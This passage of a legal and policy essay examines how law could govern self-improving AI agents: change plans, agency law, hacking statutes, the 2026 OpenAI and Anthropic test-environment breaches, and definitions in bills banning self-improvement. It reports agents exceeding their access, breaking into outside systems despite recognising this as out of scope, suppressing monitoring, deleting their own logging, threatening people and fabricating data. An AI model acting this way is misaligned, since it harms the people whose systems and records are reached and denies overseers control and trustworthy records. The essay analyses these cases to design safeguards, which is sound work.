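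No single vendor has made a substantial modification here. A change plan could partly address this by listing the systems that use the product's output and requiring the vendor, before each release, to warn those systems' operators or test the systems together. CERRE finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications.

### New abilities that nobody tests for

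The boundary check caught the ranking by urgency because the vendor had anticipated it. Suppose that in July, the agent learns from the logs to do what receptionists do and give the least popular slots to patients who have missed appointments. It makes no more wrong bookings than before and treats both patients in each pair alike, so the update passes, and some patients get worse service for reasons nobody has examined.

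Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in a different setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending-machine business. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. FDA's advice to test with data from other sites would help, but stored data can't reproduce customers working out how to exploit the agent, as they did here.

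The most practical fix is to run the old and new versions on thousands of ordinary requests and make the vendor explain every systematic difference. This is close to the JRC's idea of comparing individual answers, and would probably have exposed the July behaviour if the requests had included patients' attendance records. Outside testers could also probe each major version without a script and add what they find to the test set for later versions. Neither method finds an ability that the agent doesn't use during the tests.

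Osmond and Jego object more broadly that testing against a known baseline can't reliably validate a system that works out its own steps. This overstates the problem for the hospital agent, because testers can check the final booking whatever steps the agent took. But if they checked only bookings, they would pass an agent that opened patients' clinical notes to get the bookings right, as this one did in March. The testers therefore need to check the agent's actions as well as its results.

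### Agents that edit their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds of changes in about two weeks, far too fast for monthly approvals. The vendor can automate the tests to keep up, but an agent that gets enough attempts will eventually pass by luck.

For example, suppose a version of the hospital agent has a true error rate of 2.3% on bookings, which is over the limit. It will still pass about one time in five, by making 40 mistakes or fewer in a sample of 2,000 requests. If an automated loop submits ten versions of that quality, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the release test should use different requests from the ones the agent practises on.

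An agent that can edit its scaffold may also interfere with the evidence, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when it deleted the code that logged its tool calls. The test set, the logs and the program that controls release must be stored where the agent can't change them. The vendor can go further and approve a library of possible edits in advance, as the designers of the self-improving credit agent did. Regulators then know the full range of scaffolds they are approving, but the agent can't find an improvement that isn't in the library.

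None of this works for systems like Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrite their tools during a task. They would have to keep their scaffold fixed while in use and save improvements for the next release. A law requiring this would remove much of the benefit of such a design, so it would make most sense for high-risk uses.

### Why a change plan can't cover open-ended improvement

A change plan depends on the fixed, external standard that limits self-refinement. In the hospital plan, that standard is the test set and the error limits. A plan can cover even a recursive system such as Hyperagents, because a regulator could still test every version on the same tasks.

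An open-ended system can change the standard as well. A plan can require new approval for each such change, as the hospital plan does for changes to its tests, but then the process is no longer open-ended. If the plan instead approves future standards that nobody can yet describe, it doesn't limit anything. The company also couldn't write an honest impact assessment, because it would have to predict the risks of systems designed by methods that don't exist yet. Nannini and colleagues call systems "science fiction" if they modify their own goals or field of use without outside control, so they did not design their compliance method for such systems.

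The vendor's work in the autumn faced a more basic obstacle, because the successor that the agent was helping to build was a new product with no earlier approval to which a change plan could be attached. CERRE explains that under the AI Act, a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes can avoid the general-purpose model duties under certain conditions, but not if the model poses systemic risk. A frontier developer would therefore probably still have to assess and reduce the risks of such a model, but these duties don't require anyone to approve the next model's design in advance.

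## Limiting what an agent may access and do

In March, the hospital agent opened two patients' clinical notes using a login that gave it more access than it was permitted to use. Rules about an agent's purpose or about later changes would not have covered this.

Lawyers have dealt for centuries with people who exceed what an employer or client allowed, and for about forty years with people who access computers without permission. The law in both areas applies only partly to AI agents, largely because it often depends on what someone knew or intended.

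### Authority in agency law

Agency law covers cases in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which both parties agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must then act only for the principal's benefit.

Actual authority is what the principal has indicated the agent may do. It includes implied authority, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes as what the agent reasonably understands its authority to be at the time. If a manager tells a receptionist to keep the calendar full, the receptionist can reasonably assume that the job includes phoning patients, even if the manager didn't mention it. The receptionist has much less reason to assume that it includes reading the patients' clinical notes.

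Apparent authority protects outsiders. If the hospital gives someone a badge and a desk at reception, patients can reasonably believe that this person is allowed to offer them appointments. The hospital may then have to honour an appointment even if the manager had privately forbidden it. The belief must come from something the hospital did, so an impostor can't create apparent authority just by claiming to work there.

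Scope of employment determines when an employer has to pay for harm that an employee does to others. If a porter knocks over a visitor while rushing a trolley to surgery, the hospital is liable even if it had told him not to run. It usually isn't liable for harm he does after leaving mid-shift to settle a private quarrel. American courts ask, among other things, whether the employee meant the act to serve the employer at least in part.

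Apparent authority is the easiest of these rules to apply to software, because it depends on what the hospital did and what the patient believed, not on whether the agent has a mind. An agent that offers a slot by text from the hospital's number can be treated the same way as a person who does so. Express permissions also carry over, and can be written as a list of records and tools. Implied authority needs some adjustment because software may not "understand" anything in the legal sense, but a court could ask what a competent receptionist would have understood from the same instructions.

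Scope of employment is harder to apply to software, because it can depend on the employee's motive and normally makes the employer liable for a wrong the employee committed. Software has no legal duties, so it can't commit a legal wrong, and it can't consent to work for anyone. A human agent who oversteps may lose their job or owe damages, but software has no job or money.

*Governing AI Agents* (Noam Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and economics to identify the problems that arise when someone delegates work to an AI agent. The agent may know things that person doesn't, has discretion over how to do the work, and may not be loyal. Employers manage the same problems in human workers with incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt warns that these methods might not work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, and he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

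Events in July 2026 support his point about monitoring. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each action would have needed about 47 hours without a break. A login that doesn't give access to the clinical notes keeps an agent out of them however fast it acts.

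### Designing agents to refuse illegal acts

*Law-Following AI* (2025), an article for the *Fordham Law Review*, proposes that the law require developers to design agents used in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse to take illegal actions even when their principals order them to. The article contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when breaking it would do their principals more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. It says there may be a market for henchmen.

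*Law-Following AI* proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights, so they would not have to be legal persons. Fines and lawsuits against the people responsible would discourage the use of agents that break the law on their users' behalf. In the most sensitive settings, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. Earlier proposals usually relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. The paper argues that this is no longer necessary because models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability.

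One objection is that giving duties to software treats it as a person. The article replies that an agent can have a duty if it can understand a law and try to comply with it. But the duty would affect the agent's behaviour only through the people who build and deploy it. A legislature could get much of the same result, without creating a new kind of legal actor, by requiring developers to build agents that refuse specified acts.

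It is also unclear which laws the agents should follow. The article does not require perfect obedience to every law. It gives priority to foundations such as the core of criminal law, and would let agents take some actions that might be illegal. That is sensible, because an agent that stopped at every legal doubt would be useless. But a drafter would have to specify how much legal risk is acceptable, and an inspector would have to check whether the agent had stayed within that limit.

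An agent may also understand a rule and still break it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a legal complaint that draws on METR's report about the July attack. According to the complaint, some agents' reasoning showed that they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and they did not try to alert any humans. This doesn't refute the proposal, which concerns agents designed to refuse, because OpenAI was running these agents without the filters it uses in its products to block dangerous hacking. But a regulator would have to test how agents behave, since testing their legal knowledge would prove little.

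A law-following agent would have left the clinical notes closed only if opening them was illegal. The agent opened them with the hospital's login, and the hospital's lawyers could argue about whether reading them to settle a booking clash breaks health-privacy law. Employers forbid many things that the law allows, so even law-following agents need limited permissions.

### Unauthorised access and intent

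The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue.

The Supreme Court interpreted the second part of that rule in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person breaks this part of the law by entering files, folders or databases that are closed to them, not by misusing ones that are open to them. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can close off part of a computer or whether only a technical barrier can.

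The hospital agent exceeded its access if the hospital's written list counts as a limit, but not if only technical barriers count, because its login opened the notes. Either way, hacking law is a poor tool for this kind of overreach, because the hospital would be complaining about a break-in to its own computers with a login it had issued.

The agents clearly had no authorisation to access Hugging Face's systems, but it is hard to prove that anyone intended the break-in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a Justice Department policy under which prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a court can't try an agent for what its reasoning log contains. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the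 published reports would read like an indictment that included a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Johnson's experts disagree about whether prosecutors could bring a case. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not rely on the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim that it didn't know its agents were capable of this. That argument is persuasive, but it shows only that later companies knew a break-in might happen, which is closer to recklessness than to awareness of a particular break-in.

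The law firm's note on Mondaq suggests using the Act's recklessness standard against companies that switch off safeguards while leaving a route to the internet. However, the offence, as quoted in the note, requires a person to access a computer intentionally and "as a result" recklessly cause damage, so recklessness about the damage would not be enough if the access was unintended. The note also cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program that spread through university and military computers without further direction from its creator. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it intended to keep its agents contained.

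The federal government's position is not entirely clear. An executive order in June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. However, the director of the FBI suggests in Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models in order to commit crimes. The bureau had not publicly announced an investigation of the companies when that report appeared in early autumn.

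Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. But a claimant under the state's computer-crime law still has to prove that the company "knowingly" accessed a computer system or caused it to be accessed.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can have permission from its user but not from the website it visits. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can, with a customer's permission, log into their Amazon account and place orders. Amazon, which owns the servers, had not agreed to this. It sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of accessing accounts covertly and ignoring requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

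In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon's platform. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the ban on 4 August. It held that users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon through the agent. The reason, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, was that Comet needs a user's direction to shop there. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

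That ruling concerned only the temporary ban and Amazon's chances of winning, so the lawsuit can continue in the trial court. In practice the users' permission prevailed, but the court's reasoning was about who did the accessing, so it is still arguable whether a website can bar its own customers from sending an agent.

The reasoning works well when the agent does what the user asked. But suppose a user asks for batteries and the agent, on its own, opens a stranger's order history. The user did not direct that step and the developer may not have known about it, so a court might find that neither of them accessed the account, even though the stranger's data was exposed. A statute could close this gap by specifying who counts as having accessed a computer when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

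### The incidents of 2026

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of experimental models in a test environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents had permission to attack targets inside that environment. In July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's live systems that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

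According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. There had been earlier signs. Bot Mutiny reports the allegation that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher traces suspicious activity by the agents on Hugging Face to 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event.

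Legal action began in early August, when 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). On 29 September, LASST, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The complaint relies on California's computer-crime law, but LASST brought it under the state's unfair-competition law, which requires LASST to show that it was itself injured. LASST claims that its staff lost dozens of hours briefing people about the incident. Its founder said that the obvious plaintiff, Hugging Face, was not taking action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

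California served a subpoena on OpenAI the same day, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges unfair competition, based partly on OpenAI's assurances about safety, and public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

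The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, knew its test environment was flawed and ran the tests anyway. It largely avoids the question of whether anyone intended the break-in. Emails and meeting notes can prove what people knew when they decided to run the tests, but the state still has to prove its allegations.

**OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal.** According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and Australia found out from an email. The access was public knowledge by the beginning of October. The California complaint lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the systems that agents accessed as a result of OpenAI's testing and development. Whatever the agent's task was, OpenAI could not have authorized it to open these records, because OpenAI had no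 right to open them itself.

California then sued OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the lawsuit cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites. It adds that the "more than 80" losses of control in the complaint are OpenAI's own count of incidents during testing, not confirmed attacks on outsiders.

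Anthropic was also testing its models' hacking skills, and had told them they had no internet access. But some of the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models entered the live systems of three outside organisations. Mondaq reports that Anthropic found the breaches in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own test transcripts. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches.

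The LASST and California suits name only OpenAI. Bot Mutiny notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, has confirmed that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, but the investigation concerns possible harm to consumers generally.

Ohm's substitution gives a different result here. An Anthropic employee who had been told that the network was sealed would have a decent defence that every computer on it seemed to be part of the exercise. An employee who had written down that the attack was out of scope would not have that defence. The two companies' incidents look alike to the victims, but a law based on the agent's apparent knowledge would treat them very differently.

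These incidents show agents exceeding their permissions, but they are not in themselves evidence of self-improvement. The agents entered other people's computers, but the published accounts do not describe them retraining themselves, rewriting the method that produced them or building successors. In its complaint, California mentions recursive self-improvement as a goal AI companies are rapidly pursuing, and blames the Hugging Face attack on poor testing.

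Limits on agents' access and actions matter for any law on self-improvement that relies on human oversight. Boone reports that, according to California, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that during ordinary work, they could also do it while helping to build the next model, and the company's records of who approved what would be much less useful.

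### A list of permitted acts or of forbidden ones

A law can limit an agent to what is on a permitted list, or allow it everything except what is on a forbidden list. The hospital agent already has a permitted list, which covers the calendar, appointment requests, phone numbers and texts to patients. A forbidden list would instead bar it from changing medical records, sharing patient data outside the hospital or making medical judgements.

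| What the agent does | Under the permitted list | Under the forbidden list |
|---|---|---|
| Opens clinical notes to settle a booking clash | Breach | No clear breach, because nobody thought to forbid reading |
| Uses the hospital's own translation tool on a patient's message | Breach, though harmless | Allowed |
| Texts a patient that she isn't ill enough for an early slot | Allowed, because it may send texts | Breach |

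The permitted list blocks what happened in March without anyone having to predict it. It is also easy to enforce, since the hospital can issue a login that gives access only to what is on the list. The drawback is a steady stream of requests to add harmless things. Staff who tire of these requests may widen the login, which brings back the original problem.

A list of permitted tools can't control how an agent uses them. The Claude model that threatened to reveal personal information in Anthropic's simulated company could have made the same threat with a short list of tools that included email. Limits on use have to be prohibitions, which work best when they are few and easy to recognise.

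A drafter will probably need both a list of what each agent is permitted to access and a set of general prohibitions. A legislature can't write a list for every agent in every hospital, but it can require deployers to write one and to limit the agent's access to what is on it. The statute itself can prohibit all agents from a few actions, such as entering other people's computers without permission or disabling monitoring.

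The lists should also specify where an agent may act. Anthropic's models had permission to attack, and their instructions assumed they could reach nothing outside the test network. A list of approved targets enforced by the network would not have depended on that assumption.

The wording of a prohibition can bring back the problem of intent. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. If the court granted that order and the agents broke into another company's computers, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't known about that break-in either. An order to keep agents inside an approved environment would be much easier to apply, because the court would only have to decide whether they got out.

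### Fault or strict liability

Under a fault rule, a victim has to prove that someone was careless, reckless or acted knowingly, while under strict liability the victim only has to prove that the agent caused the harm. In the Boston 25 News report, Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, compares the AI companies to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. This is a fault argument, because it blames the owner for the missing lock. The traditional common-law rule for wild animals makes the owner liable even if the tiger escaped from a well-locked cage.

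A patient whose notes the hospital agent opened would have a reasonable case against the hospital under a fault rule, because the hospital was careless with the login. The vendor may also be at fault if it knew the agent tends to use whatever it can open and didn't warn the hospital.

Suppose the login was properly narrow and the agent found a way around it. Under a fault rule, the patient could lose against both the hospital and the vendor, because the hospital was not careless and the vendor may have tested the agent thoroughly without ever seeing this behaviour. Strict liability would give the patient a claim, but the statute has to specify who pays. It could make the hospital liable for anything its own login opens and the vendor liable for anything the agent reaches by getting past a working barrier, so that each pays for failures of the part it controls.

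Strict liability would still do little for patients who lose no money, as will often happen when an agent only reads a record. To cover these cases, a drafter could set a fixed sum in damages for each record opened.

The choice also affects how companies behave. Mondaq advises companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, since a written risk analysis can help to defeat a claim of recklessness. This encourages people to think before they switch off a safeguard, but it can also protect a company that ran a bad test if it kept good records, although those records would not be a defence under strict liability.

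However, under strict liability, some companies would search less thoroughly for breaches because they would have to pay for each one they found. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching its own transcripts, and two of the victims might otherwise never have known. A strict rule therefore needs to be paired with a duty to report incidents.

Strict liability is better suited to compensation than to crimes that carry a prison sentence, where most people expect proof of a guilty mind. A legislature could instead make it a crime to recklessly run an agent with serious hacking skills in an environment that can't contain it. Prosecutors would have to show what the people in charge knew about the environment when they started the test, or when they restarted it after a failure, but not that anyone intended a break-in.

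## Banning self-improvement: how a law would define it

Tighter permissions would have kept the hospital agent out of the clinical notes but would not have stopped it from writing its successor. In September 2026, members of Congress proposed two bans on at least some of the ways AI systems improve AI systems. Whether either ban would work depends mostly on its definitions.

### From the Beijing red line to the bills of 2026

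In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the one on self-improvement, under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". On a literal reading, a system that could improve itself without approval would cross this line even if it never did so.

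The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would set up a federal testing programme. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that match or exceed people in most domains and might modify themselves to get around human control. The bill treats self-modification as a warning sign but would not make it an offence.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard reports that both went to committee.

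Representative Ro Khanna of California then announced the Human Control Over AI Act, which directly targets self-improvement. He released a summary through CNBC, but the news site TNW had not seen the bill itself (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*), so its wording is much less certain than that of the Sanders-Casar Act.

Other proposals came from outside Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers were also seeking a ban on superintelligence in the UK, where the MP Alex Sobel has a bill. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called in September for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams, Abdul El-Sayed, then a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed banning recursive self-improvement altogether.

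### What Khanna's ban would cover

The ban in Khanna's summary would cover models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. It would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, so in practice it would work as a licensing requirement.

The first part depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna defined it on television as "AI that can train itself", without people training it any more, and said that nobody can build this yet. Amodei uses the same term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as writing that this "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic".

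The ban would stop nothing that companies do today if "self-improvement" has Khanna's meaning, but it would stop a good deal of the current work at a leading laboratory if the term has Amodei's. A company charged under the Act would argue for Khanna's meaning, and a prosecutor could quote Amodei in support of the broader one. A court will have to define the term if the bill does not.

The second part is easier to apply because it names particular things. Containment and shutdown controls are mostly software and settings, so an inspector can compare them before and after a change. Changes to "core objectives" are harder to check because nobody can read a model's learned goals from its weights. The developer may not know what those goals were, let alone whether they have changed. A drafter could refer instead to the agent's standing instructions and the rules for scoring it in training, which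 are written down.

Khanna would make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, but the ban on self-changing models lists only objectives, containment and shutdown. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent deleted the code that logged its tool calls, which changed none of the three listed items unless "containment" includes monitoring. Adding logging and monitoring to the list would close this gap.

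### What the Sanders-Casar Act would cover

The Sanders-Casar Act has three relevant parts: a ban on superintelligence, restrictions on systems that seem to be heading towards it, and a pause based on computing power.

Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, narrowed their public definition of superintelligence during September. The first version is in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The second is in their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

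| | First summary | Press release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Potential | Includes systems that people could easily modify to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Danger | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

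Current models match people at a broad range of tasks, so the first version could have banned products already on sale. The second almost certainly would not, but it doesn't specify whether systems are compared with an average person or with the best expert in each domain, and that choice could easily move the date of the ban by years. It also doesn't list the domains, so nobody can determine whether a system has passed people in most of them.

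The alternative test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, has a more obvious problem because no one can measure that ability directly. Evaluators would have to infer it from narrower skills such as hacking or weapons design, and careful evaluators could disagree about how many of those skills would be enough.

The second part covers self-improvement. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. In the press release, Casar adds "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

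The word "capacity" makes this part very broad. Any good coding agent can edit its own scaffold if given access to the files. If that is enough, the clause covers most coding agents now in use, including those that never touch their own code. Deception raises the same problem, since some models in the scientific-integrity test made up data without disclosing it. Unless the final text requires a minimum degree of skill, it would be hard to name a leading model that has none of these characteristics.

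The third part, the pause, applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard, until the department is fully staffed and has made the required rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. A frontier developer could not train a successor. Nor could it retrain a released model that turned out to help hackers, unless the Act makes an exception for safety repairs. Such an exception would need to protect work like ReSI's loop, which retrains a model to resist harmful requests.

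The pause would not stop research below the threshold. A company could keep using a model it had already released to look for better training methods, test them on small models and save the results. When the pause ended, it could use all of them at once. In the growth model, the company's largest models would stay the same while its software kept improving. The pause would still give regulators time, but the first model trained afterwards might improve on its predecessor by more than usual.

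### Four definitions and four activities

These proposals define what they forbid by a **process** (a model recursively improves itself), a **capability** (a system exceeds people in most domains), an amount of **computing power**, or the **absence of human approval**. The Sanders-Casar Act combines capability and computing power. Khanna's proposal starts from a process, and the Beijing red line starts from the absence of human approval.

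To compare them, suppose that each is the whole of the law, in its simplest form, and that a frontier developer does the following:

- An engineer asks a coding agent to write part of the training program for the next model, reads the result and adopts it.
- A program runs hundreds of short training runs with different settings, such as how quickly the model adjusts to new data, and keeps the best. No language model is involved.
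- An agent repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold and keeps the versions that score well, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.
- A model designs, trains and tests a more capable successor, with no human decisions between the start and the finish.

A ban meant to prevent runaway improvement should forbid an AI system from building its successor without human help, but it should not restrict the engineer or the tuning program. Whether to ban rewriting a scaffold is harder to decide, because doing so is fairly harmless in a confined experiment and less so inside a company's main research system.

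| | Process | Capability | 10²⁵ operations | No human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a coding agent | Allowed | Allowed | Banned once the large training run begins | Allowed |
| Automated tuning | Allowed, since the method stays fixed | Allowed | Allowed on small models, banned on large ones | Banned, if each setting needs approval |
| Agent rewriting its scaffold | Banned | Allowed | Banned only if the model is large and the scaffold counts as part of the system | Banned |
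| Model training its successor unaided | Allowed, if "itself" means the same model | Allowed until the successor exceeds people | Banned only if the successor is large enough | Banned |

The process definition misses the most important case, because a model that trains a successor does not change itself. Adding "or a successor" would cover that case but would also ban the engineer's coding agent. To avoid that, the drafter would have to limit the ban to changes the AI makes without human review, which would make it an approval definition.

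A capability definition allows everything in the table until the resulting system is too powerful to be legal. The developer may find this out only by testing the finished system, when the danger already exists. Sanders and Casar's precursor clause addresses this by applying earlier, but as written it would probably also ban the engineer's coding agent.

Computing power has little to do with self-improvement. People who wrote every line of code by hand would break the rule if they trained a large enough model, but an AI that trained an efficient successor on its own might not. Unlike the other definitions, though, the threshold offers certainty, because a company can calculate the number of operations before a training run begins, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

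The approval definition comes closest to the right answers. In the table, it gets only automated tuning wrong, and a law could fix that by letting a person approve the range of settings in advance. The definition's larger weakness is that companies can easily comply with it.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development illustrates the problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote the company's definition, under which Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". All the work in that 26% therefore has human approval by definition. The Beijing red line also requires human "assistance", but that would hardly change this, since the person who made the request could claim to have assisted. Bengio's phrase "fully autonomous" leaves the same loophole if a single human decision is enough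 to disqualify a process.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the people giving it don't understand what they approve. They quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying that people now have to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one produced. They propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI, and that work on it stop if they can't. A drafter could build this into the definition by counting an approval only if a responsible person can explain the change.

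A legislature that can't yet decide where the line belongs could require monitoring first. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from a Democrat and a Republican, would do this without banning anything. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, it would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems do AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could also ask developers to estimate how much of this work is completed without human review. Drafters need that figure to predict what a definition based on approval would forbid. However, evaluators would request it under testing agreements between the government and developers, so a developer with no agreement might not have to answer.

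### How a compute threshold wears away

A fixed threshold gets weaker every year because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently improved threefold a year or more. If the rate stays at threefold, a capability that first took 10²⁵ operations will take 10²⁵ / 3^t operations after t years.

| Years after the law sets the threshold | Operations needed for the same capability |
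|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ |

After two years, a developer could train a model as capable as the ones the law was written for with a ninth of the permitted amount of computation. The 2025 Senate bill set an even higher threshold, defining an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At this rate, that is equivalent to giving developers about two extra years.

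The Sanders-Casar Act would address this by having the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold annually. If the secretary cut it by two thirds every year, developers could never get more than a threefold advantage before the next adjustment.

That works well as long as efficiency improves steadily, but each cut covers more developers. By the fourth year, the threshold for an "advanced" system would be close to the 10²³ operations that the European Commission uses as a reference point for ordinary general-purpose models. Many of the developers covered would be universities and small companies far from the frontier. The secretary would have to choose between covering them and leaving out the most efficient developers.

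A yearly schedule also works worst when algorithms are improving fastest, which is when the threshold matters most. If AI doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, a threefold yearly gain would become a ninefold one (3²), and the threshold could be nine times too high by the next adjustment. A drafter could let the department change the figure whenever the evidence requires it. The 2025 bill lets the Secretary propose a completely new definition of an advanced system by rule, which could replace the count of operations with a better measure.

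Even a perfectly adjusted threshold counts only training, so it would miss whatever an agent gains from a better scaffold.

A threshold set in dollars can stop covering equally capable models as training gets cheaper. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns of powerful systems. It covers a system only if training it costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If algorithms improve threefold and hardware about 1.5-fold each year, as in Genewein and colleagues' figures, and prices fall to match, the cost of training a model with the same capability falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $22 million after one year and $5 million after two.

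The revenue test makes the bill even less suitable for limiting self-improvement. The test applies to systems that a company offers to others, so a model that a company kept in-house to build its next one would be exempt, however much it cost. The OpenAI model that led to the Hugging Face breach was also unreleased.

### Can a red line be concrete and still track the danger?

The 25 AI researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed were sceptical that anyone could define an effective red line for automated AI research, though Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of them ranked it as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

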